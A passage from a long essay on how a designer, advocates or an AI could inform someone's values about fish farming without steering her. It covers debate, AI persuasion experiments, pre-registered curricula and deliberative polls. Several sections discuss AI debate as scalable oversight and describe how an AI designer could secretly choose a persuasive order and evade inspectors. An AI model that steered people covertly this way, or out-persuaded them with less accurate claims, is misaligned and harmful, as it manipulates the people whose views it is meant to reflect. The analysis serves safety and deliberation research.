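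This is an advantage of using advocates, but it depends on paying people by results. An investigator on a salary, who wants other experts to respect her work, might search both sides without any prize. Timing can also discourage an advocate. Beniers and his coauthors point out that once one side has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop looking unless it is paid for that outcome too. Making the advocates search in turn solves this more cheaply, but if time is limited, each side has less time to search.

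Competition can leave people knowing less than collusion would. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies that each decide whether to let customers find out if its drug would work well for them. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works well for them is above 50%. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If both do, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so each does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. If they colluded, both would tell customers everything, because that maximizes their combined sales.

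The problem goes away if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can never be less informative than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party alone can reveal as much as all of them could together. Ana's advocates should therefore be free to discuss each other's proposals, and they need the same archive, because the advocate for a phase-out can't tell her how many farmed fish die if only the fish farms know.

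Their theorem assumes that information is free, nobody can drown out anyone else, and everyone discloses at the same time. The last assumption fails in a hearing where people take turns. An advocate might withhold a fact he wants Ana to know because it would provoke a reply that hurts his case more than the fact helps it.

### Where values differ from product quality

In these models, the listener's task is over once she knows whether a drug works for a customer. Ana might learn everything the advocates know about fish pain and fishing villages and still have no settled way to weigh one against the other. The person in List's example reached opposite conclusions about national service without disputing any of the facts. With someone like that, each advocate would try to get their own principle accepted first, and neither would have a hidden fact to expose.

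Silence is also harder to interpret. Milgrom's salesman knows which facts will help him, because every buyer prefers a better product. Suppose a few large companies own most fish farms. This might turn Ana against the industry, or reassure her that few small farmers would lose their living. An advocate may leave it out because he can't predict her reaction, so she would be wrong to treat his silence as an admission that the fact hurts his case.

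There may also be more than two positions worth considering. Ana could decide that fish farming should continue with better methods of slaughter. A fact about how to stun fish before killing them would help her see this, but an advocate of a phase-out may be reluctant to mention it because it makes farming less objectionable, and a defender of the industry may be reluctant because it draws attention to current practice. A third advocate would mention it, but someone has to think of appointing one. Each new advocate also takes time from the others, and with enough of them Ana would again have too much to read.

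### Taking turns with Ana's cards

If the advocates take turns, each does best to present his strongest card first. Ana then reads the cards in one of the two orders the search engine produced when it alternated its results. She ends at +2.13 if the advocate for a phase-out opens and −2.5 if his opponent does. This range of 4.63 is much narrower than the 8.25 available to a designer who can order all four cards freely. With advocates, the designer chooses only who opens, but that choice still determines which side Ana ends up on.

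A coin toss would take that choice away from him but leave the result to luck. An AI could instead put a simulated Ana through both hearings and average her verdicts. The result is −0.19, on the same side as the average over all 24 orders. A hearing with a real person can be more balanced if the opener speaks first and last and his opponent takes both turns in the middle. Ana's verdict is then +1.5 or −1.88, depending on who opens, and the range falls to about 3.4.

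Long turns undo most of this. If one advocate presents his whole case before the other begins, Ana ends at +3.63 or −4.25, depending on who goes first, a range of almost 7.9. An opener with no time limit could do even better by padding the end of his case with dull cards, as the designer did under full disclosure. A fixed number of short turns prevents this, because a dull card then uses up one of the advocate's turns. It also gives each advocate a reason to fit as much as he can into each turn, which matters if one is much better at it than the other.

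### How people respond to two sides

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on adversarial hearings in the early 1970s, several of them with Allan Lind. In one, students judged a man who had injured someone in a fight and claimed self-defence. The experimenters first gave some of the students similar cases in which the defendant was guilty, to make them expect guilt again. Everyone then heard the same facts about the fight, either from one neutral presenter or from two opposing lawyers. The earlier cases had less influence on those who heard opposing lawyers. This is good evidence for the procedure because only the way of presenting the facts differed.

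In a second, less encouraging experiment, law students played lawyers who had to buy the facts of a case one at a time. Those whose client had the weaker case searched harder than neutral investigators did, so the court heard a more even set of facts than the case contained. The extra searching helps a listener who might otherwise miss the weaker side's best points. But it misleads her if she judges a question by the number of points on each side, even if everything the advocates say is true.

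A rule against false statements doesn't keep witnesses neutral either. Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird showed people a fight and then called them to testify for one side, for the other, or for the court. The witnesses had no stake in the outcome, but those called by one side gave accounts that favoured it, according to listeners who didn't know who had called them.

Thibaut and Walker also found that people preferred adversarial hearings. The experimenters accused participants in a business game of spying on a rival team. Participants were more satisfied with the hearing when their own lawyer spoke for them, whether or not they won the case. Ana might likewise object less to being influenced by two open partisans than by a neutral expert whose sympathies she couldn't see. That counts in the procedure's favour, but it is little evidence of how far she could be moved.

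Even when a hearing is perfectly balanced, the listener may judge the evidence with bias. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the conclusions between the studies, so the same method supported deterrence for some readers and opposed it for others. Readers on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both, they reported holding their original views more strongly.

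If Ana gives half weight to any card that goes against her initial leaning, where she starts affects where she ends, even when the advocates say exactly the same things to her. When the advocate for a phase-out opens the hearing, she ends at +3.3 if she began in favour and −0.1 if she began against.

Later research supports Lord, Ross and Lepper's first finding better than their second. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found that people said they had become more extreme, but measurements of their attitudes before and after did not show this. In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people generally moved in the direction of the evidence they saw, whatever they had thought before. So opposing evidence seldom seems to drive people further apart, though they may still judge it by a double standard. Lord,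 Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) reduced this bias by asking readers whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling readers to be fair had no effect. An advocate could ask Ana the same question, and would certainly want to when she dismissed one of his cards.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people hear competing frames, which are ways of describing an issue that draw attention to different considerations. A limit on city growth, for example, can be described in terms of protecting open space or the price of housing. In experiments they published in 2007, two frames of similar strength tended to cancel each other out. When one was stronger, it usually had more influence on people's opinions, even if they heard the weaker one more often. Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking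 other people how persuasive each frame was, so a strong frame was not necessarily a good argument.

In their later work, frames that people encountered together neutralised each other, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about each message as it arrived stuck with their first opinion instead. If a hearing were spread over several weeks, its designer would therefore need to know which kind of listener Ana was to tell which advocate had the advantage. He could avoid this problem by having both advocates speak at every session.

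### AI systems that argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by making two of them debate before a human judge. They hoped that telling a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that a person could judge an argument between machines that knew far more than she did. In a small test, two programs argued about which digit appeared in a picture. The judge, also a program, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, and they could reveal only real ones. It identified 88.9% of digits correctly from six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% from six chosen at random. The test closely resembles Ana's hearing because the debaters could select evidence but not invent it. However, each picture had a correct answer, and the question at Ana's hearing may not.

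Debate can also help human judges. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from human experts who could. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single expert, who sometimes argued for a wrong answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether claims about it were true. In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

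The danger of a lone adviser was clearest when judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only about half of these judges kept the right answer. Debate also helped mainstream judges more clearly than sceptics. The sceptics' accuracy was 4.7 points higher after a debate than after a single adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

Rahman, Issaka and their coauthors then asked AI models to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, these imitations judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The higher accuracy is useful for checking facts but worrying for value extrapolation, because an AI that consults a model of Ana needs the model to respond to arguments as she would. A model that reasons better than she does may reach verdicts she would not.

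More recent results on AI judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, using a design that controls for judges who already know the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more reason for hope about weak AI judges. It also describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Debate worked best of the four at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved. If that pattern holds for human judges, Ana would be easiest to mislead in the debates that would matter most, those between systems far more able than she is.

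All these experiments use questions whose correct answers the experimenter already knows. They show that debate can lead people towards those answers, but there is no known correct answer for checking Ana's verdict on fish farming. The nearest equivalent would be to repeat the debate several times, varying the debaters and who speaks first, and see whether she always ended on the same side.

### When equal time is not equal force

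Two advocates with equal time may still be unequally persuasive, and recent experiments suggest how much this could matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, most of them with a model that was trying to change their mind about a political issue. The most effective instruction they tried was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

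The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a rule against false statements would have restrained them. But somebody would have to enforce the rule. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. So Ana can't be expected to catch false statements herself, and an opponent who has to catch them uses up his own turns.

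The 2026 experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved listeners by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, and the AI moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI typically wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters typically wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

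Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by about four points. But when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

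So the organiser of a hearing should limit advocates' words as well as their time. That would remove much of an AI's advantage over an expert, but it wouldn't make a beginner equal to a champion, because the human groups also differed in how many claims they made and how much they changed people's views.

None of these persuaders faced an opponent, so we can only guess what would happen if they did. For a rough illustration, suppose the advocate for fish farming opens and his opponent is more persuasive, so her cards count for more. The AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters. Multiplying cards A and C by this factor moves Ana from −2.5 to about −1.3, so she still opposes a phase-out. But the AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as members of the public, and with that factor she ends at about +1.4, now favoring one. A designer may therefore be able to decide the outcome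 just by appointing a strong advocate for one side and a weak one for the other.

Two advocates that use the same AI model may still be unevenly matched, because the company that makes the model may have trained it to argue some positions less readily than others, or not at all. Hackenburg and his coauthors warn that suppliers could favor one side of a contest by deciding what their models will argue for, even when everyone has equal access to the models.

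One advocate could also have access to more information about the listener than the other. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model senders who use personal data to decide which facts to disclose to each receiver. They find that this can benefit both senders and receivers, but that laws requiring consent to collect such data help receivers when competition among senders is limited or lopsided. If one of Ana's advocates has read her diary, the other should be able to read it too.

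Waiting might reduce the difference between strong and weak advocates. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A verdict given a year after the hearing would therefore depend much less on either advocate's skill. It might also depend less on the facts, because Ana could have forgotten them too.

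### Who chooses the question and the sides

Someone chooses the question before the advocates speak, and that choice can affect the result if Ana is undecided. If the question is whether to phase out fish farming, an undecided Ana leaves it in place. If the question is whether to keep subsidising it, an undecided Ana might let the subsidies lapse. Her average across the two hearings is −0.19, close enough to undecided for the choice of question to matter. The advocates can object to the question, but they have to use their own speaking time to do it, and both may be content with a question that leaves out a third option.

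Somebody also decides how many sides there are and who speaks for each. Giving two sides equal time can suggest that informed opinion is evenly divided when it isn't, which critics of journalism call false balance. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Slightly over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although most climate scientists had come to think that human activity was contributing. To test how such coverage affects readers, Derek Koehler later told all his participants how many experts took each side of various questions, and also showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing near-unanimity from real disagreement.

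Whether a view has an advocate can be informative. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, models interest groups that compete to find experts who will represent them in the press. Such experts are easier to find when expert opinion is divided, so if a group finds one, the public learns something about expert opinion. A designer who supplies an advocate for every view destroys this signal. He could instead tell Ana what proportion of experts is on each side, though Koehler's results suggest that she might not make enough use of this information.

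False balance is easiest to recognise when experts can settle the question, as they partly can with whether fish feel pain. A designer could reasonably refuse equal time to a view on that question that almost all the relevant scientists reject. He can't use the same test for the claim that fish pain matters less than human livelihoods, because no group of experts has the authority to settle that for Ana. If he denies that claim an advocate because he finds it callous, he has put his own values into the procedure. But if he gives an advocate to every moral view that anyone holds, he must find time for the view that fish suffering doesn't matter at all and the view that it matters as much as human suffering.

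He could avoid judging the views himself by giving an advocate to any position with enough public support. Once he has published the threshold, the rule is hard for him to bend, but it favours whatever people already think. For most of history, for example, hardly anyone would have supported an advocate for fish. This bias is a problem because the procedure is meant to find out what Ana would think if she knew more.

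## A curriculum fixed and published in advance

Like an advocate at a hearing, the designer of a curriculum can adjust the material as he goes. If card A persuades Ana less than he hoped, he can add a film about fish pain, and he can stop once she agrees with him. A rule could prevent this by requiring him to publish a plan before Ana starts, listing the items she will see, their order and format, and where the course will end. He would then have to follow the plan however she reacted.

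### The model from science

Researchers pre-register a study by publishing their plan for collecting and analysing the data before they see any. Without a plan, a researcher can get the result she wants without falsifying anything. Suppose a drug does nothing, and she tries it on five equal batches of patients. After each batch she checks all the data so far, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If she stops as soon as a check is positive, she has about a 14% chance of announcing that the drug works. If her registered plan allows only one check, after the fifth batch, the chance is 5%.

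A designer who watches Ana has the same freedom, because he can end the course as soon as she reaches a verdict he likes. Even if he has to show her all four cards, choosing their order still gives him the steering range of 8.25. Once he has registered an order, the range is zero, because he has nothing left to decide.

Registration also lets people check and test the course in ways they couldn't with a conversation. Critics can read the whole course before Ana does, notice that card D is missing, and object while the designer can still add it. Others can repeat the course with different readers or in reverse order and publish the results. Ana can check afterwards that she got the course the designer announced.

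### Choosing the result before registering

All this restricts what the designer can do after he registers the plan, but not what he knows when he writes it. Scientists can accept this because they usually don't know how their data will come out when they register. A researcher who looked at her results and then "pre-registered" an analysis that suited them would be cheating.

A designer who can simulate Ana is in much the same position as that researcher. He can try all 24 orders in private, find that A-C-D-B gives the highest verdict, register that order, and follow it faithfully. He tells her nothing false, leaves nothing out, and changes nothing after registration, yet he chooses her verdict as freely as if he had never registered anything. Registration does reduce the range of verdicts from 8.25 to zero, but only after he has made his choice.

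So pre-registration limits a designer roughly in proportion to his ignorance. Suppose he knows how far each card would move Ana on its own, but isn't sure whether she gives most weight to the first card or the last. With the usual halving in either direction, the table shows the highest and lowest verdicts he can expect on average, depending on how confident he is that the first card counts most.

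| His confidence | Highest | Lowest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.75 | −1.69 | 2.4 |
| 75% | +1.72 | −2.50 | 4.2 |
| 90% | +2.93 | −3.68 | 6.6 |
| 100% | +3.75 | −4.50 | 8.25 |

He keeps some influence even at 50%, because he can put the unwelcome cards in the middle, where they have little effect either way. He would lose all his influence only if he also had no idea how the cards would affect her.

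An AI that extrapolates people's values would be near the bottom of this table. It needs an accurate model of Ana to work out what she would want, and it could use the same model to predict how any curriculum would turn out. We could forbid it from simulating her before it registers a plan, and inspect its records to check that it complied. But a system that knows her well may be able to predict her reactions without running anything an inspector would recognise as a simulation.

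Publication also helps less here. A critic who looks at A-C-D-B sees all four cards, two on each side. To show that the order is biased, she needs to predict Ana about as well as the designer can. He could give critics access to his model so that they could run the other 23 orders and publish the verdicts. That would expose him, but it would also let strangers experiment on a detailed copy of Ana's mind.

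### How well human designers have done

Human designers know much less, but there is some evidence of what they achieve. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks province by province, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, drawn from 29 provinces. Students who entered high school a year apart in the same province might have used entirely different books. They compared the gap in attitudes between these year groups with the gap between the same year groups in provinces that did not switch that year. This removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces and of any nationwide change in attitudes.

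Students who had used the new Politics textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and of free markets, as the government had intended. They must have known that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, and they could find other accounts online. A curriculum can evidently change the views of people who have good reason to suspect its purpose, so publishing it gives them only limited protection. However, the survey covered one elite university, and the textbook writers didn't have to limit themselves to true statements, so it doesn't show how far facts alone would have influenced the students.

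The government could not simply choose students' values, even though it had years to prepare and controlled every classroom. It wanted students to care more about the environment, but they came to care less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. It also wanted them to adopt a broader, multi-ethnic sense of national identity, but Cantoni and his coauthors found no statistically significant effect.

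An American experiment is closer to Ana's question. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One spent a week on the ethics of eating meat, with a ten-page essay by the philosopher James Rachels, an optional eleven-minute film and a fifty-minute discussion. The other spent the week on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

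One week of teaching seems a small cause for a change in what people eat. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and that another nudge might reverse the effect if it was real. Meat purchases did not rise again in the two months of available data, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. The researchers had pre-registered their main hypotheses about opinions, but not their analysis of the receipts, because they didn't know what those data would look like. They had therefore not committed in advance to details such as the $4.99 cut-off. The result is more credible because it has been replicated. A separate study by Jalil and colleagues also found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying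 Meat Ethics*, the original team repeated the lesson with 730 students in three more classes and again found that students ate less meat.

All three authors expected the lesson to change students' opinions. Cokelet and Singer also expected it to change what students bought, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference in purchases. If specialists can disagree this much about their own course, registration would constrain them, because they would have found it hard to select a curriculum for its result and harder still to select one for a particular student.

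The experiment also suggests that a plan may need to fix who leads the discussions. The leaders volunteered for whichever topic interested them more, and every leader of a meat discussion was a vegetarian. Some told their students so. Schwitzgebel suspects that this social influence had the largest effect, followed by the film and then rational argument, though his coauthors think reason may have played a larger part. If he is right, a designer could publish the complete reading list and still keep most of their influence by choosing the discussion leaders.

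### Four repairs

If one designer may know too much, opposing parties could draft the curriculum together. Employers and unions sometimes choose an arbitrator by taking turns striking names off a list until one is left, and the two sides in Ana's case could do the same with the 24 possible orders of her cards. When both sides can predict her verdicts, each strikes the orders it likes least, and the one left comes from the middle of the list. Her verdict is −0.25 if the side that wants a phase-out strikes first, and −1 if the other side does. The two verdicts differ by only 0.75, and both are on the same side of zero as her average over all the orders.

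This works much less well when only one side can predict Ana. Suppose the side that wants a phase-out can predict her perfectly and strikes first, while its opponent strikes at random. On average, the surviving order will be about the third best for the informed side, and the third-highest verdict on the list is +2.75. Both sides therefore need the same model of Ana, and they still have to agree which cards exist and how to word them. If they negotiate over the cards and wording instead of taking turns, two good predictors will in effect be bargaining over her verdict, and the side with less to lose if talks fail will get more of what it wants for reasons unrelated to the question about fish.

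The result of a lottery among registered curricula depends on who may enter. A designer who writes every entry can submit only the six orders that begin with card A, all of which leave Ana in favour of a phase-out. If each side enters its favourite, neither controls the draw, but Ana has an even chance of ending at +3.75 or −4.5. A lottery over single items at least makes the result depend on several draws instead of one. The organiser also has to limit how many curricula each group may enter, because a group that submits nine against its opponent's one has a 90% chance of winning.

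Another repair is to use a drafter who doesn't know whose values are at stake. He can still fit the course to people in general, though not to Ana. The Chinese textbook writers, for example, did not know their readers individually. Schwitzgebel and his coauthors chose their film partly because earlier research had found that it prompted more online viewers to ask about vegetarianism than some other films did. In the card example, if three-quarters of readers give most weight to what comes first and the rest to what comes last, a drafter who knows this but nothing about Ana has an average range of about 4.2, so concealing her identity cuts his influence in half.

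Concealing the question from him would cut it further. He might write a general course on food, animals and work without knowing that anyone will ask about fish farms. But then the course might barely mention fish, and somebody who knows the question would have to decide whether the course was good enough. An AI that already has a model of Ana can't forget it, so a separate system would have to draft the course, with no access to that model and no way of guessing whom it was writing for.

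Ana could also approve the plan before she begins. This gives her a veto and makes it harder for her to complain afterwards that someone imposed the course on her. But she would find it difficult to use the veto well, because she doesn't yet know the subject, and any description of the cards detailed enough to help her judge them would already start teaching it to her. Suppose she sensibly demands that the cards alternate between the two sides. Eight orders meet this demand, and their verdicts range from −3.25 to +2.5. The designer's range falls from 8.25 to 5.75, but he can still choose which side she ends up on. If he has a model of her, he can also work out which plans she will accept.

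She would do better to approve the method of choosing a plan, such as alternate striking in which both sides use the same model. She can see that this is fair without knowing anything about fish. It would also help to tell her what verdict the designer expects from each plan, so she can see how much the choice matters.

### Two standards for fair content

A designer can register an unfair curriculum as easily as a fair one, so critics need a standard to judge it by. German schools have such a standard in the Beutelsbach Consensus. In the 1970s, experts on civic education disagreed about whether it should help to change society or strengthen the existing constitutional order. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Beutelsbacher Konsens zur politischen Bildung*, representatives of both camps met in Beutelsbach in 1976 and failed to agree. Afterwards one participant, the political scientist Hans-Georg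 Wehling, wrote down the minimal principles he thought both camps shared, and these later won general acceptance.

*The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) sets out three principles. Teachers may not catch students off guard, by any means, to implant desirable opinions and keep them from forming their own judgment. Teachers must present matters that are controversial in scholarship or politics as controversial in the classroom. Students should become able to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence the situation. Critics thought this last principle encouraged selfishness, and a later version adds the perspectives of other people affected and a share of responsibility for society as a whole.

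*Der Beutelsbacher Konsens als Teil des Professionswissens von Deutsch* (2023) describes the consensus as binding in schools, although it is not a law, and notes an informal impression that most trainee teachers of German knew little about it. Ministries and school authorities judge compliance case by case. According to *Beutelsbacher Konsens und „Neutralitätsgebot“* (2025), from Brandenburg's education ministry (MBJS), a teacher may tell a class that in her opinion a certain party holds inhumane positions, provided that she opens the claim to discussion, but she may not tell them that she thinks a party is great. She does not have to treat all views as equal, since the ministry expects teachers to identify anti-democratic positions as such. The federal agency for civic education takes a similar position in *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* and adds that state civic education must itself stay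 strictly non-partisan.

Such judgments can be hard to predict. In 2025, a student in Stendal asked a teacher whether he had voted for the far-right party AfD. The teacher said no and, by his own account, added that AfD voters must be rich or immoral. The school authority reprimanded him for breaching neutrality, and he sued. Three weeks before the trial, the authority removed the reprimand from his file, which it described as routine after a certain period, so no court decided whether he had broken the rule. A designer who promised to follow the Beutelsbach principles would be promising to respect a tradition of argument about fairness, and he could often find an expert who agreed with him.

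Medicine has a more detailed standard. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments, and an international collaboration publishes the International Patient Decision Aid Standards for them. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest revision, on which 202 people from 26 countries voted. The standards contain seven criteria that material must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that the collaboration considers essential for reducing bias, and 54 that are desirable. To adopt a change, the organisers required 66% agreement in each of four groups: patients, health professionals, policy makers and researchers.

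*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) requires a decision aid to state the decision, list the options, including doing nothing where relevant, and describe the benefits and harms of each in a balanced way. The aid must also rest on the best available evidence, with full citations, disclose who paid for it, and include a date and a policy on updates. The desirable criteria include showing options side by side and giving both survival and death rates. Giving both rates would guard against the wording effect seen earlier among philosophers.

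Policy makers can use the list to certify decision aids. Much of it is easy to check, such as whether a leaflet has a date, but balance takes more judgment. *Providing balanced information about options in patient decision*, a research review, included 64 articles, of which 13 defined balance and 42 measured it. One good test is to ask undecided patients whether the material seemed balanced, but the collaboration lists this as desirable, not essential. It also requires developers to disclose their funding, but a ban on money from anyone who gains or loses by the patient's choice is only desirable.

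A designer who registered A-C-D-B could meet much of both standards. He presents the controversy as a controversy, gives benefits and harms two cards each, and can cite evidence for every card. He would violate both standards if he left out the case for fish farming, and the medical criteria might lead him to print the cards side by side. Neither standard would require him to test how the opposite order affects Ana's verdict. Both do more to control what goes into the pool than the order in which she sees it.

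### Questions nobody planned for

A fixed course can't respond to the person taking it. Suppose Ana misreads card D and thinks that beans would replace farmed fish, when the card says that boats would catch more wild fish. The card now moves her by +3 when it should move her by −3. Her average over all 24 orders rises from −0.47 to +2.34, so one misunderstanding has changed her mind. A teacher would have quickly corrected her. Repeating the course will not reveal the mistake, because a simulated Ana will make it every time.

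Fixing a curriculum in advance means assuming what its readers already believe. Reinhardt, who taught civics, advises teachers to look first at the class. If the students disagree, the teacher need only moderate. If they all agree, she should bring in the missing views, and if they are bored, she may have to provoke them, perhaps with her own opinion. What counts as balanced teaching therefore depends on the students, and a plan that suits a divided class may not help one that agrees.

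The designer could register some responses in advance. After each card, Ana might answer a question about its content, and if she answered wrongly, she would see a second explanation, also published in advance. He should test only whether she can restate the card, because if he also registers responses to her agreement or disagreement, he is again adapting the course to her views, though at least openly. Even simple checks soon make a plan hard to inspect. Ten questions with two possible responses each produce 1,024 routes through the course, and a critic would have to read many of them to be sure that none was slanted.

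He could also answer Ana's questions and publish a record of every departure from the plan. An AI could then run one simulated Ana through the course as published and another through the course with answers, and report both verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the departures did no harm. If they differ, someone has to decide whether the answers cleared up a mistake or pushed her toward a different verdict, and will probably have to read the transcript.

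The best way to prevent misunderstandings is to try the course on other people first and rewrite whatever confuses them. The medical criteria list repeated rounds of user feedback as desirable. But the trials would also show the designer how people react to the course, and registration protects Ana only as long as he doesn't know how people react. Someone else could run the trials and tell him only which sentences people misunderstood, not what they came to think about fish farming.

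## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

None of these methods stops a determined designer on its own, so it makes sense to combine them. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies do this with members of the public. Every participant gets the same briefing, experts who disagree answer participants' questions, and the organisers divide people at random into small discussion groups. These are probably the fullest attempts so far to inform real people about contested questions without steering them.

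The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. A deliberative poll is therefore an attempt to extrapolate the views of a whole population. The organisers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to learn about and discuss the issue, and then repeat the survey. A citizens' assembly usually meets over several months and ends with a vote on recommendations.

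### A weekend in Dallas

One of the best-documented deliberative polls, America in One Room, took place in a Dallas hotel in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States to attend for a long weekend. It also recruited a control group of 844, who answered the same questionnaires but did not attend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes each step.

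The five issues were immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers took most of them from an earlier survey of what the public wanted to hear about in the presidential campaign. On these issues, they chose 47 specific proposals that candidates or other policymakers were already debating. The printed briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and short videos covered the same material. Experts with opposing views and a non-partisan advisory committee checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page lists the briefing materials alongside the results, so critics can compare the two.

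Participants stayed in the same group of about 13 all weekend. Group discussions alternated with sessions in which all participants questioned a panel of experts or decision makers who disagreed with one another. The organisers trained moderators not to hint at their own views. Moderators tried to cover the arguments in the briefing and invited participants to add others. Each group agreed on questions for the panel and could send other questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event. Participants could therefore ask about things the briefing left out, and they were less likely to hear only what they already believed than if each had searched alone.

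At the end, participants again rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a confidential questionnaire. The groups never voted or tried to reach agreement, so nobody had to side with a majority in public.

The organisers still appointed the advisers and the panels, worded the proposals and set the order of the topics. Someone also has to decide which questions a panel hears. In a later poll, 104 groups each picked their two most important questions, 208 in all, but a 90-minute session has time for only 18 if each takes five minutes. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) mentions a method of combining similar questions from different groups into "superquestions" within minutes. Whoever designs the method affects which concerns reach the experts.

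More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, so few moderators can have openly tried to sway their groups. These answers are weaker evidence that the moderators had no influence, because people's ratings of the chatbots in the earlier experiment on dilemmas didn't predict how far their values had moved.

### What changed, and for how long

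Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals, with many people at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved significantly closer together on 20 of these, according to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). The share of Republicans who wanted the country to resettle fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for protecting people who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. However, the parties ended slightly further apart on a Green New Deal. The control group hardly changed, so events in the news can't explain the shifts.

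On average, participants moved left on four of the five issues and right on the economy, where support among Democrats for the most ambitious redistributive proposals changed by as much as 40 points. These mixed shifts are evidence against a briefing that favoured the same side throughout. But they also mean that the overall direction depends partly on the choice of topics, as Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the same organisers and equally careful briefings, a poll on the economy alone would probably have moved people right, and a poll on immigration alone would probably have moved them left.

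Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. A difference in voting lasted longer. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. The researchers attribute this to participants' greater political engagement. However, participants had agreed to give up a weekend, while controls had only agreed to answer questions, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their votes.

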